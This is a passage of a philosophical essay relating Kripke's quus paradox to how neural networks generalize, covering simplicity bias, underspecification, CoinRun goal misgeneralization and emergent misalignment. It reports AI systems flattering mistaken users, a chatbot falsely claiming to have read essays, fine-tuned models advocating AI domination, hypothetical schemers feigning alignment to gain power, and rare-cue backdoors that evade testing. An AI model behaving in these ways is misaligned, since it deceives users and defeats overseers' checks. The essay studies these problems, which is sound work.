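Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis did this on a much larger scale in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (2019). Their network had seven inputs of 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output of 0 or 1. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so the network could in principle compute any of 2¹²⁸ functions, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. They set the weights at random up to 10 billion times and recorded which function resulted. Some functions came up again and again, and the frequencies differed by many orders of magnitude. If all functions had been equally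 likely, the chance of getting any function twice would have been less than one in a billion billion.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the researchers estimated it by how far each function's list of 128 outputs could be compressed. The common functions were all simple, though some simple functions were rare. The upper limit on a function's probability fell exponentially as its complexity rose.

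These networks had random weights, and training might have a different bias. In *Deep Neural Networks Have an Inbuilt Occam's Razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues therefore trained networks on a seven-input problem of this kind, varying the spread of the initial random weights. Untrained networks strongly favored simple functions when the spread was small, and much less so when it was large. After training, both kinds fit all their examples. When the target was simple, the networks with the stronger bias predicted the remaining outputs well and the others did much worse. When the target was complex, neither kind did well, as one would expect from the no-free-lunch theorem. How often each function appeared among untrained networks, combined with how well it fit the data, accurately predicted what training produced.

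Mingard and colleagues found that the bias toward simple functions roughly offset the greater number of complex ones. There are roughly 2ᴷ functions of complexity K. If all functions were equally likely, functions of complexity 100 would come up 2⁸⁰ times as often as functions of complexity 20, and simple functions would almost never appear. If each function's probability is instead proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two factors cancel, and all levels of complexity are about equally likely.

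Suppose a bias of this strength also applied to a network that learned the 3,249 small sums, so that each extra bit of description halved a function's probability. Consider quus-like functions with a threshold from 57 to 1,023 (up to ten binary digits) and a fixed answer from 0 to 7 (three digits) beyond it. Each would need 13 bits for these two numbers and t bits for the switch itself, so each would be 2ᵗ⁺¹³ times less probable than addition. But there are 967 × 8 = 7,736 of them, nearly 2¹³, so together they would be only about 2ᵗ times less probable. If t were 5, they would together be about 1/30 as probable as addition. A strong preference for addition over each rival can thus be a much weaker preference over all of them combined. Similarly, arguments that count the misaligned functions compatible with some training data are incomplete without each function's probability.

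The actual bias depends on the network's design. A network that takes in each number as a separate token would have learned nothing about 68 from these examples, because 68 does not occur in them. Its answer to 68 + 57 would depend partly on the arbitrary values that the token had before training. If a network of ReLU units instead takes in numbers as quantities, its output consists of a limited number of flat or sloping pieces, so as both inputs keep growing in a fixed proportion, the output eventually follows a straight line. That line could match either addition, which rises steadily, or quus, which stays at 5. The position codes that changed how language models added longer numbers are another example of bias from design. Training can also change which function a network computes even after the network fits every example, as happened when a small transformer grokked addition modulo 113.

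### Producing an answer and being right

An inductive bias is a good explanation of why training produces one function and not another that fits the same examples. Experiments can settle this causal question, but the answer does not establish that the function favored by the bias is the correct one.

Suppose a delivery firm charges a dollar per kilogram for an order of two items, but a flat $5 if either item weighs 57 kilograms or more. If all weights are in whole kilograms, the charge is the quus of the two weights. The firm trains a network on past orders, none of which included an item that heavy, and the network learns to add. When a customer orders items of 68 and 57 kilograms, the network quotes $125. Its bias toward simple functions explains the quote, but the correct price is $5. Real tariffs and tax rules contain many such thresholds.

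The simplest continuation is sometimes the right answer. When a puzzle book asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the answer is 10, and a network with a suitable bias will get it right. The answer is correct because of what the puzzle's author and readers expect from such questions. They could instead have agreed on a game in which the first person to think of a less obvious rule wins.

We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a mistake from an exception built into the function. If a model's only wrong two-digit sum is 28 + 28 = 46, we can say that it computes addition with one mistake or a deviant function with none. Each description consists of the rule for addition, one pair of numbers and one answer, so they are about equally long. Addition is the simpler function, and Lewis might count that in its favor, but we would still need to explain why its simplicity justifies counting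 one of the model's answers as wrong.

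## What could make an output correct

Before training, a network's weights are arbitrary, but the network already computes a function. Given 68 and 57, it might output −3.2 every time. Nobody would call this a mistake, because nobody has yet given the network a task. Kripke described a similar case, in which a speaker uses a mathematical sign without meaning any particular function by it. If someone asked her to apply it to 68 and 57, causes in her brain might determine a single answer, but that answer would be neither right nor wrong. The function a network computes describes only what the network does. To say that 5 is the wrong answer to 68 + 57, we also need a rule for what the output should be, and we need to explain where that rule comes from.

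### Correctness and obligation

Some philosophers, including Daniel Whiting, take Kripke's normativity condition to involve obligations, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Whiting thinks a word's meaning permits speakers to apply it correctly and obliges them not to apply it incorrectly, although other considerations can override both the permission and the obligation. Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss accept that meaningful words have conditions of correct use but deny that any obligations follow.

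Boghossian, in *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited*, agrees with these critics about obligations. A speaker who means addition by "+" ought to answer 125 to 68 + 57 if she wants to tell the truth and something else if she wants to mislead her audience, but 125 is the correct answer either way. Boghossian still counts correctness as normative in a weaker sense, because to call something incorrect is to find a defect in it. For example, a false belief is defective even if the believer ought to have formed it given misleading evidence.

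Allan Gibbard defends the strong view with an example. One ought not to believe both that snow is white and that nothing is white, and this seems to follow from the meaning of "nothing". The obligation holds even if a demon will blow up the world unless one believes both. Boghossian replies that the obligation comes from the nature of belief, since one can hope for or desire the same contents, and hopes and desires are subject to different norms, if any.

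The weak sense is enough for a network. A music box with a bent pin can play a wrong note, even though it has no duties. Boghossian mentions musical scores, dances and ways of folding a bicycle as standards of the same kind as the meaning of a word. Once someone adopts such a standard, later performances are correct or incorrect by it. A network's output can therefore be incorrect even if the network cannot have obligations. But 5 is correct by quus and incorrect by plus, so we still need to know what makes one of them the standard for a particular network.

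### What the training objective scores

Training already involves a score. For the small network that learned 3,249 sums, the training program might compute

loss = the average of (output − target)² over the 3,249 examples

and adjust the weights to lower it. It is tempting to say that the correct outputs are the ones that make the loss as low as possible. But addition and quus both give a loss of 0. The examples do not include 68 and 57, so the formula has no target to compare with 5.

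The loss also can't expose a mistake in the targets. Suppose someone typed 28 instead of 38 as the target for 19 + 19. A network that adds would then have a loss of (38 − 28)² / 3,249, or about 0.03, which is worse than the loss of 0 for a network that answers 28 here but adds everywhere else.

If we instead defined the loss as an average over all pairs of numbers and treated the 3,249 examples as a sample, every pair would need a target. Somebody would then have to decide whether the target for 68 and 57 is 125 or 5.

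Language models first learn to predict text, including text that contains errors. If "19 + 19 =" occurs 100 times, followed by 38 in 98 cases and by 28 in two, a model gets the best training score by giving 28 a probability of 2%. Developers often continue with human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict their ratings. The reward model can score answers that nobody has rated, but it is itself a network trained on finitely many ratings, so we can ask whether its scores are right. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, point out that reward models track the combined preferences of crowd workers, who often prefer an answer that supports a mistaken user to one that disappoints them. If a high score made an answer correct, 28 might be correct for a user who insisted on it.

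### What the designers intended

The natural objection to such a score is that the developers wanted true answers, not flattering ones. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends the view that a chatbot's sentences are true or false because of this intention. A thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" has no intentions, but its makers designed it to display the truth. Similarly, ChatGPT's designers wanted it to produce true sentences that answer the user's question. Such intentions can be very general. If a father and son named Samuel share an e-mail address and a bank's computer sends a message there to "Samuel", the name refers to one of them, even though no employee had either in mind.

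Designers' intentions can also decide whether rounding counts as an error, which the weights left open. When a network runs in bfloat16, the chip rounds 256 + 1 to 256 whatever the designers intended. That answer is acceptable if they wanted sums that are right to about three digits, but it is a mistake if they promised exact sums.

But intentions don't always settle what counts as correct. A team may want a network that adds whole numbers without considering what the network should do with a negative number, or its members may want different things. Stone and Stojnić contrast chatbots with the older programs that generate bank letters and railway signs, whose engineers decided which words would express which information. No engineer decides what a chatbot will say in a particular conversation. The engineers can still want whatever it says to be true, but that aim is much less definite for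 a poem or a piece of advice than for a sum.

The skeptic can raise a more basic objection by asking what makes the designers' intentions concern addition and not quaddition. Citing those intentions therefore moves Kripke's problem from the network to the designers. This is still some progress, because if people mean anything definite by "add", then a network they built to add has a definite standard of correctness.

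### A rule in the prompt

The user of a language model can also state a rule in the prompt. If the prompt is "Add the two numbers, but answer 5 if either is 57 or more", the correct answer for 68 and 57 is 5. If it is just "Add the two numbers", the correct answer is 125. Changing the prompt can therefore change which output is correct while the weights stay the same.

But the words in the prompt have to be interpreted. If the standard were the model's own interpretation of them, anything the model did would count as following the rule. When a language model carried digits incorrectly in response to a written procedure, the researchers could count this as an error because they read the procedure in the ordinary way. The standard therefore comes from what people ordinarily mean by the words, which the skeptic also questions. Explaining "add" in the prompt would only supply more words to interpret.

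Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, concludes from this regress that our most basic purposes must be ones we don't represent. If a person puts a purpose into words or represents it in thought, it can guide her only if she already has the purpose of taking the representation one way and not another. If she had to represent that second purpose too, she would need a third to determine how to take it, and so on.

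### The hoverfly's rule

Millikan's example of such a purpose comes from the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot until something flies past and then darts off to intercept it. He turns by an angle that depends on the image on his retina:

turn = angle of the image − (speed of the image / 10) ± 180°

The angle is in degrees from the center of his view and the speed is in degrees per second. For an image at 60° moving at 100° per second, the formula gives 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, a turn of 130°. The formula works because female hoverflies are all about the same size and cruise at about 8 meters per second.

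The fly almost certainly doesn't consult any representation of this formula. Millikan thinks that conforming to it is nevertheless one of his purposes, because the mechanism that makes him do so exists today partly because it helped his ancestors catch females. Similarly, the heart's purpose is to pump blood, not to make a sound. On this account, purposes can differ from dispositions. A normal male is disposed to dart after pebbles and distant birds, but chasing birds is not one of his purposes. A blind male has lost the disposition to intercept females but still has the purpose.

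Millikan then constructs her own version of quus. Suppose that no male in history ever met a female whose image crossed his retina at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. The *quoverfly* rule is to stay put at those speeds and follow the formula at all others. This rule fits every past success, but Millikan argues that conforming to it is not why the ancestors succeeded, since the explanation is just as strong without the exception. Similarly, a coat keeps its owner warm because it has a fur lining, not because it has a fur lining and is red. Even if every normal male had a blind spot at those speeds, staying put would not be part of his purpose, because it never helped any ancestor reproduce.

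This argument assumes that the exception really is a complication. Millikan acknowledges that she relies on a distinction between natural properties and artificial ones like grue, but she does not try to defend the distinction. Her answer to Kripke therefore needs something like Lewis's naturalness.

Because nobody is born with the rule for addition, Millikan also has to explain purposes that animals acquire. A rat that falls ill after eating something will avoid anything that tastes the same. If it eats soap and falls ill, it acquires the purpose of avoiding that taste, even if no rat has eaten soap before, and even if an infection caused the illness. The rat's inherited way of learning and its experience together determine the new rule. She thinks that human ways of learning, together with ordinary schooling, similarly determine what people mean by "plus", but she leaves the details to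 psychologists.

### Gradient descent as selection

Training a network preserves what has worked, as do the processes Millikan described in animals. In *gradient descent*, the usual training method, a network has the weights it does because of how earlier changes to them affected the loss. Networks do not breed, so they are more like the rat than the hoverfly. The training method corresponds to the rat's inherited way of learning, and the training examples to its experience.

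By this comparison, the damaged adder and the badly trained one differ in whether 28 is the correct answer to 19 + 19, even if both give that answer and their weights are identical. The damaged network is wrong because it still has its old purpose, as the blind hoverfly does. The badly trained network, like the rat with the infection, has acquired a purpose from misleading experience, and 28 is right by that standard.

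Suppose that the small network, after learning its 3,249 sums, outputs 5 for 68 and 57. Its weights survived training because its outputs matched the sums, and a clause about 57 would add nothing to this explanation. If Millikan is right about the hoverfly, the network's purpose is to add, and 5 is an error. We could not conclude this from the loss alone. But the delivery firm with the flat $5 charge for heavy items could have trained a network on the same examples in the same order and got the same weights, and for the firm, 5 is correct. Because the two training runs are identical, gradient descent can't explain why 5 is an error in one case and correct in the other. We could include people's reasons for choosing the examples in the training history, but then the standard of correctness would come from what those people wanted.

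It is also hard to say what a language model's training selects for. Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that learning to predict missing words gives a model a purpose that concerns only words, not the world. Grindrod (2024) agrees in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, because a model could learn to predict text equally well in an artificial language whose words referred to nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that human feedback can add a purpose directed at the world, if the raters reward true answers. Grindrod finds it odd that such a minor stage of training should make so much difference, when models already write impressive text without it. This objection is not decisive, because what a system is supposed to do is separate from how well it performs. For example, a short course of training can teach a dog that already tracks well to look for a new scent.

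### Understanding without interpretation

John McDowell and Barry Stroud think that the regress of interpretations, which Millikan ends with biology, should never have started. To interpret a rule, in the sense that causes the regress, is to replace one expression of it with another, as when the speaker explained "plus" in terms of "count". If understanding always required this, nobody could understand anything, because each interpretation would need another. But people do understand rules, so there must be a way of understanding a rule without interpreting it. Someone who has learned arithmetic hears "68 + 57" as a question about a sum, with no intermediate sign that she might have taken to stand for quus.

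On this view, it is simply a fact that she means addition. The skeptic missed it by considering only facts that one can describe without mentioning meaning, and those do leave open whether she means quus instead. Stroud calls the skeptic's challenge an "unsatisfiable demand" because it requires something that a person could recognize before she understood any language, and that would then tell her how to use one. Colin McGinn objects that Kripke relies on the premise that facts about meaning reduce to other facts, but never defends it.

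This position is called *non-reductionism*. Boghossian, though sympathetic to it, has argued that it makes following a rule hard to understand. To apply a rule, a person must infer what it requires in the case at hand, but inferring is itself a way of following a rule, so another regress begins. Alexander Miller replies that training in a practice enables people to apply a rule they accept without any further inference. He does not offer this as a reduction, because the training and practice he has in mind already involve meaning.

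If non-reductionism is right, the designers' intention to build an adder is an intention about addition, and the skeptic's question about its content is misguided. The implications for the network itself are less clear. A pocket calculator answers 125 without interpreting anything, and we don't conclude that it understands addition. Claudine Verheggen, another non-reductionist, proposes the further condition that to have standards of correctness, one must be aware that one might be mistaken, and that this awareness must come from talking with others about a shared world. The small network clearly doesn't meet this condition. A language model does at least exchange words with people who correct it, but it is much harder to say whether it is aware of anything.

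### The people who correct the output

The *skeptical solution*, which Kripke proposes on Wittgenstein's behalf, starts from the concession that no fact about a speaker makes it true that she means addition. Other people may still say that she does if her answers agree with theirs often enough and her mistakes are not bizarre ones like 5 for 68 + 57. Saying so is useful, for example when you want to buy five apples from a grocer. The standard objection is that the solution undermines itself and loses the idea of meaning after all. If there are no facts about which rules people follow, there is also no fact about which rule governs the sentence "She means addition", so nothing distinguishes proper uses of it from improper ones.

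We can treat people's corrections as a standard without accepting the skeptical solution. If a network outputs 28 for 19 + 19 and an accountant changes it to 38, that is good evidence of what the network is supposed to do. Corrections can also extend to new cases, unlike a fixed set of examples. But although people's agreement can settle which function the network is supposed to compute, it doesn't make an answer true. Millikan compares two ways of going wrong at chess. A player who moves the pieces by different rules is like someone who uses "plus" for a different function, while a player who knows the rules but fails to checkmate is like someone who gets a sum wrong. Similarly, everyone in an office could accept 28 as the sum of 19 and 19 and be wrong.

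### Whether a chatbot's sentences can be false

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models lack such intentions. They therefore deny that a chatbot produces a false sentence when it outputs "Nineteen plus nineteen is twenty-eight", even though it seems to.

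To support the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. They think most people would judge that she has said something false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners naturally took it to mean the sports equipment. They extend the point to all words, because any string of letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages. The intentions need not be conscious or easy to put into words.

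They support the second premise by pointing out that training teaches a model only to predict tokens. If English had the same grammar but its words had very different meanings, a model trained on the same text would end up with the same weights. This extends the problem of codes that arose for the plus network to a whole language. They also observe that a model encodes "bat" the same way whichever kind of bat is meant. That is true of the model's input, but Grindrod explains that later layers replace this encoding with ones that depend on the surrounding words.

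*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) describes how a model's text could be meaningful even if the model has no intentions. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, although the copier intends nothing. A program that swapped the names in human sentences might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which would be new, false and meaningful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a copier preserves the meaning of the original, whereas a language model responds only to statistical patterns in its training text. They think users pretend that a competent speaker produced the output, much as someone might read a trail left by an ant in the sand, and that users can learn truths this way.

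Stone and Stojnić reject the first premise. In one of their examples, Dr. X writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a child but accidentally sends it to a nurse, who carries out a medical test. Dr. X never intended to tell the nurse anything, but the nurse can fairly claim to have followed instructions. Stone and Stojnić also argue that critics of chatbots need the outputs to be meaningful. ChatGPT told the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it had read every word of her essays when it had not retrieved them, and the obvious complaint is that this was false.

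The example of Dr. X shows that a message can mean something its author never intended for that reader. It does not quite show that words can have meaning when nobody intends anything, because Dr. X did intend to write an English sentence. But that question hardly matters for checking sums. Even if "28" means nothing until a user reads it as a number, anyone who reads it that way can see that it is not the sum of 19 and 19.

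### Standards that engineers can use

Engineers have to decide which outputs to fix even if no one ever answers the skeptic. The best standard for this is a written specification that developers and users read in the same way, with an independent method of checking outputs against it. The specification might require the exact total of any two whole numbers of up to 20 digits. An ordinary adding program can then check any number of answers, including answers to sums that were not in the training data. The skeptic can question the words of the specification and the workings of the program, but could also question the requirement that a bridge carry 40 tonnes. These doubts give an engineer no reason to prefer 5 to 125 as the answer to 68 + 57.

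A prompt can serve as a specification for a single conversation, as long as the developers have decided which instructions take priority when two conflict. No program can reliably check advice or essays, so developers have to rely on people's judgments and should record how often the judges disagree. The training loss measures how well a network fits its examples, but it can't settle whether the examples are right. Selection history is useful mainly for tracing a fault. An engineer can compare the current weights with a saved copy to find out whether a network learned to drop carries or started doing so after damage.

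Gaps in a specification are a more practical worry than the skeptic's argument. If the delivery firm forgets to write down its flat charge, its engineers may not notice until a customer orders something heavy.

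## Training data that fit more than one rule

The delivery firm's past orders included no heavy items, so they fit plain addition as well as they fit the firm's real tariff. Developers of neural networks often meet this problem. A network does well on its training data and on new data of the same kind, and people discover that it learned a rule nobody intended only when conditions change. Kripke's example has the same structure, and several researchers have linked the two. It is less clear whether people who train networks can learn anything from Kripke.

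### Fifty networks with the same score

Developers usually test a network on examples that are similar to the training data but were held back from training. A good score shows that the network has not merely memorized its training examples. But the same training procedure may be able to produce many different networks that do about equally well on the test. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call such a procedure *underspecified*.

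One of their examples needs no neural network. A standard model of an epidemic has two unknown numbers: β, the number of people each patient infects per day at the start, and D, the number of days a patient stays infectious on average. While nearly everyone can still catch the disease, the number of patients grows at this rate:

growth per day = β − 1/D

If β is 0.3 and D is 10, the rate is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If β is 0.7 and D is 2, it is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Both pairs fit the early case counts equally well, but in the model about 30% of the population will be ill at the peak in the first case, and under 5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early data, the forecast depended on the fitting program's starting value for D.

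They found the same thing in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of a network called ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and changed only the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the initial weights. The copies averaged 75.9% correct on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on the pixelated ones. On average, two copies gave different labels to 16% of the ordinary photographs and to 51% of photographs showing familiar objects in unusual settings.

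With underspecification, the intended rule scores as well as other rules do, and something as arbitrary as the random seed can determine which one the network learns. In a more familiar problem, the wrong rule fits the data better than the intended one. For example, surgeons sometimes draw ink marks around suspicious spots on the skin, and a network that learns to diagnose skin cancer may rely on the ink. A network that ignored the ink would score worse on test data from the same hospitals.

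### The agent that ran past the coin

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, and training strengthens the ones that lead to reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded for reaching a coin. The game generated new levels throughout training, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Every training level therefore fit both "get the coin" and "go right".

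When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new conditions but appears to pursue a different goal from the one training rewarded.

When the coin's position was random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough to train an agent that found coins anywhere.

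If levels with the coin out of place are too rare, however, training barely favors an agent that looks for the coin over one that always runs right. Suppose they make up one level in 1,000, and the agent that runs right always misses the coin in them. It averages 9.99 points per level, against 10 for the agent that looks for the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a training method that concentrates on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. For the agent that runs right, those are the levels with the coin out of place, where it falls short by all 10 points. An idealized version of the method is provably robust against goal misgeneralization. Existing versions reduce the problem but sometimes still fail.

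When the agent ignored the coin, it might have been following the rule "go right" or heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making a wall the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. But a second part of the system, which predicts future reward, gave its highest predictions just before the wall. The two parts had learned from the same levels but relied on different features of them.

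### Narrow lessons and broad behavior

More recent and stranger cases come from *fine-tuning* language models, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for computer code and receives code with a security flaw and no warning. The model then behaved badly in about 20% of its answers to a set of test questions unrelated to programming, for example by giving harmful advice or saying that AI should dominate people. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

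The examples fit both the rule "write insecure code" and the rule "harm the user". In a second set of examples, the code was just as insecure, but the users had asked for it, for instance to teach a class on computer security, so the examples no longer fit "harm the user". Models trained on this second set did not misbehave elsewhere.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect in 2025 with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice to take up dangerous sports. They then asked why a model trained only on bad financial advice doesn't learn just to give bad financial advice. The answer, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) summarize it in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, is that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability. Roughly, the general solution fits the examples with a smaller change to the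 weights and is less damaged by small random disturbances to them. To get the narrow solution, Soligo and colleagues had to penalize the model for changing its answers on other topics.

The rule "give bad advice" applies to everything, as addition does, while "give bad advice about money and good advice about everything else" contains an exception, as quus does. People want a network that has learned small sums to keep adding when the numbers get larger, so a preference for rules without exceptions helps there. Here the same preference leads to bad advice on every subject, which is the worse result.

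Zhang and colleagues varied how the size of the weight adjustments changed during training, to see whether this made the narrow solution easier to reach. None of these schedules produced a model that fit the financial advice equally well and behaved clearly better elsewhere. They also fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The answers with the most negative votes caused broad misalignment, but those with the most positive votes also did, to a lesser degree. Perhaps fine-tuning on almost anything partly undoes a model's earlier safety training. If so, only part of emergent misalignment comes from a rule that the model learns from its examples.

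The broader rule need not be harmful. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds. It then answered questions on other subjects as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Someone in that century would have used those names, so the examples also fit the rule of answering as that person would. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) draws a similar distinction between a model's possible descriptions of what it has learned. A model trained on obvious lies might report one of its training examples, that it can say the moon is made of cheese, or the general behavior, that it gives false information.

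Researchers who study this effect can run into the same problem with their own data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. Just 40 examples of good advice seemed to remove the misalignment, and it did not return when the model was trained on bad advice again. Then the researchers noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, the second round of bad advice did misalign the model, and most of the rapid improvement from good advice disappeared. The original examples differed in both length and quality, so the first experiment could not show which difference mattered.

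Misalignment is also hard to measure. Rao and colleagues followed earlier work in having another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points to evidence that the measured rate shifts substantially with a different judge or threshold, even for the same answers, and describes the cause of the broad generalization as still contested.

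*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that researchers can often predict how frequently a model will show a trait outside its training topic from how frequently it shows the trait within it, once they have measured the relationship for that pair of topics. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on one task can make it apply what it learns later in more contexts, even if the two tasks have different aims. Models with different training histories can therefore learn different functions from the same examples.

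### Counting the functions that fit

Suppose developers train a model to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from an engineer who happens to be right every time. The labels fit two rules, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say", which give different answers only when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to notice. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a theorem. According to the theorem, if training does not favor any of the systems that do equally well on the training data, it may produce the one that imitates the engineer, even if all the feedback was correct.

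The theorem establishes what may happen but not how likely it is. Some people who worry about advanced AI try to estimate the likelihood by counting. *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the general form of the argument, which is that if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Applied to training, the argument is that so many functions fit any set of examples that we are unlikely to get the intended one. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith has discussed a version about "schemers", AI systems that pretend to share their developers' aims in order to gain power later. A schemer could have almost any ultimate goal, so there seem to be more possible schemers than well-meaning systems.

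Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. The small transformer that learned addition modulo 113 shows what they mean. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions, which left about 8,938 questions with 113 possible answers each. The number of functions that fit its training questions was therefore

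113⁸⁹³⁸ ≈ 10¹⁸³⁵⁰

and only one of them was addition modulo 113. If all of them had been equally likely, the network would have got less than 1% of the remaining questions right. It got nearly all of them right. Training does not sample functions evenly, partly because of its bias toward simple ones.

This is a good reply to an argument that relies only on counting, but it doesn't show that training favors the function the developers want. The agent in CoinRun learned to go right even though "get the coin" fit its training levels equally well, and Langosco and colleagues expect unintended goals like this to be common because they are often easier to learn. In emergent misalignment, too, the easier solution was the unwanted one. Defenders of counting arguments add that researchers learned by trial and error how to prevent memorization, and that nobody has comparable experience with the goals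 of very capable systems.

The important question is therefore which of the rival rules the bias favors for a given network and dataset. Developers can measure this in small cases by training many networks and testing them on new inputs, as D'Amour and colleagues did with their 50 copies, but they have to extrapolate to systems more capable than any that exist.

### Is this Kripke's problem?

Some researchers treat Kripke's paradox as a form of the generalization problem. Barman and colleagues draw lessons from it about how language models generalize, and Owen Lewis and colleagues treat it as part of the "age-old philosophical problem of induction". *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) groups Kripke's problem with Goodman's, as problems about what fixes a rule.

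Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same behavior is best for both throughout training. The 3,249 small sums are ambiguous between addition and quus in the same way, because both functions give the same answer to every sum.

The CoinRun researchers assumed that there was a fact about where their agent would go, and they moved the coin to find out. If the agent had gone for the coin every time, they would have had no problem, but Kripke's skeptic could still have raised the same challenge. Refuting the skeptic, in turn, would not help anyone predict what the next agent will do. The engineers' problem is therefore much closer to Hume's and Goodman's, because they ask which function training produced and assume that there is an answer. That assumption is sound, because the weights, arithmetic and decoding rule settle what a network will output.

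Kripke's puzzle becomes relevant when people ask what the network should have done. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The researchers say only that this was a mistake *if* the agent was meant to collect lines and not gems. The reward during training went to an object that was both yellow and a line. If the designers had never thought about red lines and yellow gems, there may have been no fact about which they intended. Further tests of the agent can't settle whether its choice was a mistake, so somebody has to decide.

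The same thing can happen with the concepts that developers most want an AI to have. In an essay on philosophy and AI alignment, Carlsmith imagines an AI guided by "schmonesty", which largely overlaps with honesty but differs in some unusual cases. He thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend some human concepts, particularly ethical ones, to situations unlike any people have faced, though people may still care a great deal how an AI does it.

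He doesn't think this is hopeless. Schmonesty might be close enough to honesty in every case that matters in practice, and an AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to recognize that killing people is wrong. He worries more about manipulation, because a very capable AI would have to judge what counts as manipulation in cases its users can't understand.

Barman and colleagues describe benchmarks as frozen records of past judgments. A benchmark can show that a model departs from those judgments, but people still have to decide what is correct in cases that the benchmark's creators never considered.

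### What checks, proofs and tests can exclude

Developers can test some small networks on every possible input. A bfloat16 number has 65,536 possible bit patterns, so a network that takes two of them has about 4.3 billion possible input pairs. At a million pairs a second, a computer would check them all in 72 minutes. If every answer matches addition in that format, the test rules out every quus-like rival on those inputs. The result covers only the arithmetic and order of operations used in the check, and whoever compares the answers with addition must already know that they want addition. The method also soon becomes impossible as the inputs get larger. There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of numbers with up to 20 digits, and checking them at the same speed would take about 3 × 10²⁶ years.

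A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. For example, a verifier can prove that the hand-built quus network correctly adds any two numbers between 0 and 56, including fractions. No input in that range is large enough to turn on either switch, and with both switches off the network's formula reduces to x + y. The proof fails for a range that extends to 57, because the network outputs 5 when given 57 and 0.

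Such proofs also have limits. Szász and colleagues showed that a proof about exact arithmetic may not hold for the network that actually runs. In large networks, thousands of switches can interact, and checking every combination quickly becomes impractical. Verification also requires an exact statement of what to prove, such as "the output is x + y", and nobody has a comparable statement for "the financial advice is good".

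That leaves ordinary testing, which gives much weaker guarantees. A network that fails on one input in 1,000 has only about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 random tests, so passing them all is good evidence that a network fails less often than that on inputs of the same kind, but poor evidence about rare inputs. Someone can deliberately train a model to compute a quus-like function, behaving differently when a rare cue appears. If the cue occurs in one input in a million, 3,000 random tests have only a 0.3% chance of including it.

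Testers do better when they have a particular rival rule in mind and choose cases where it would give a different answer, as the CoinRun researchers did with the permeable wall. D'Amour and colleagues used this method to check whether language models that rate the similarity of two sentences relied on gender stereotypes. They compared each model's rating of "a doctor is walking" and "a woman is walking" with its rating of "a doctor is walking" and "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The 100 models they tested differed only in their random seeds and had similar scores on the ordinary test, but the correlation between a model's ratings and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The ordinary test could not have revealed these differences, but the researchers had to suspect stereotypes before they could test for them.

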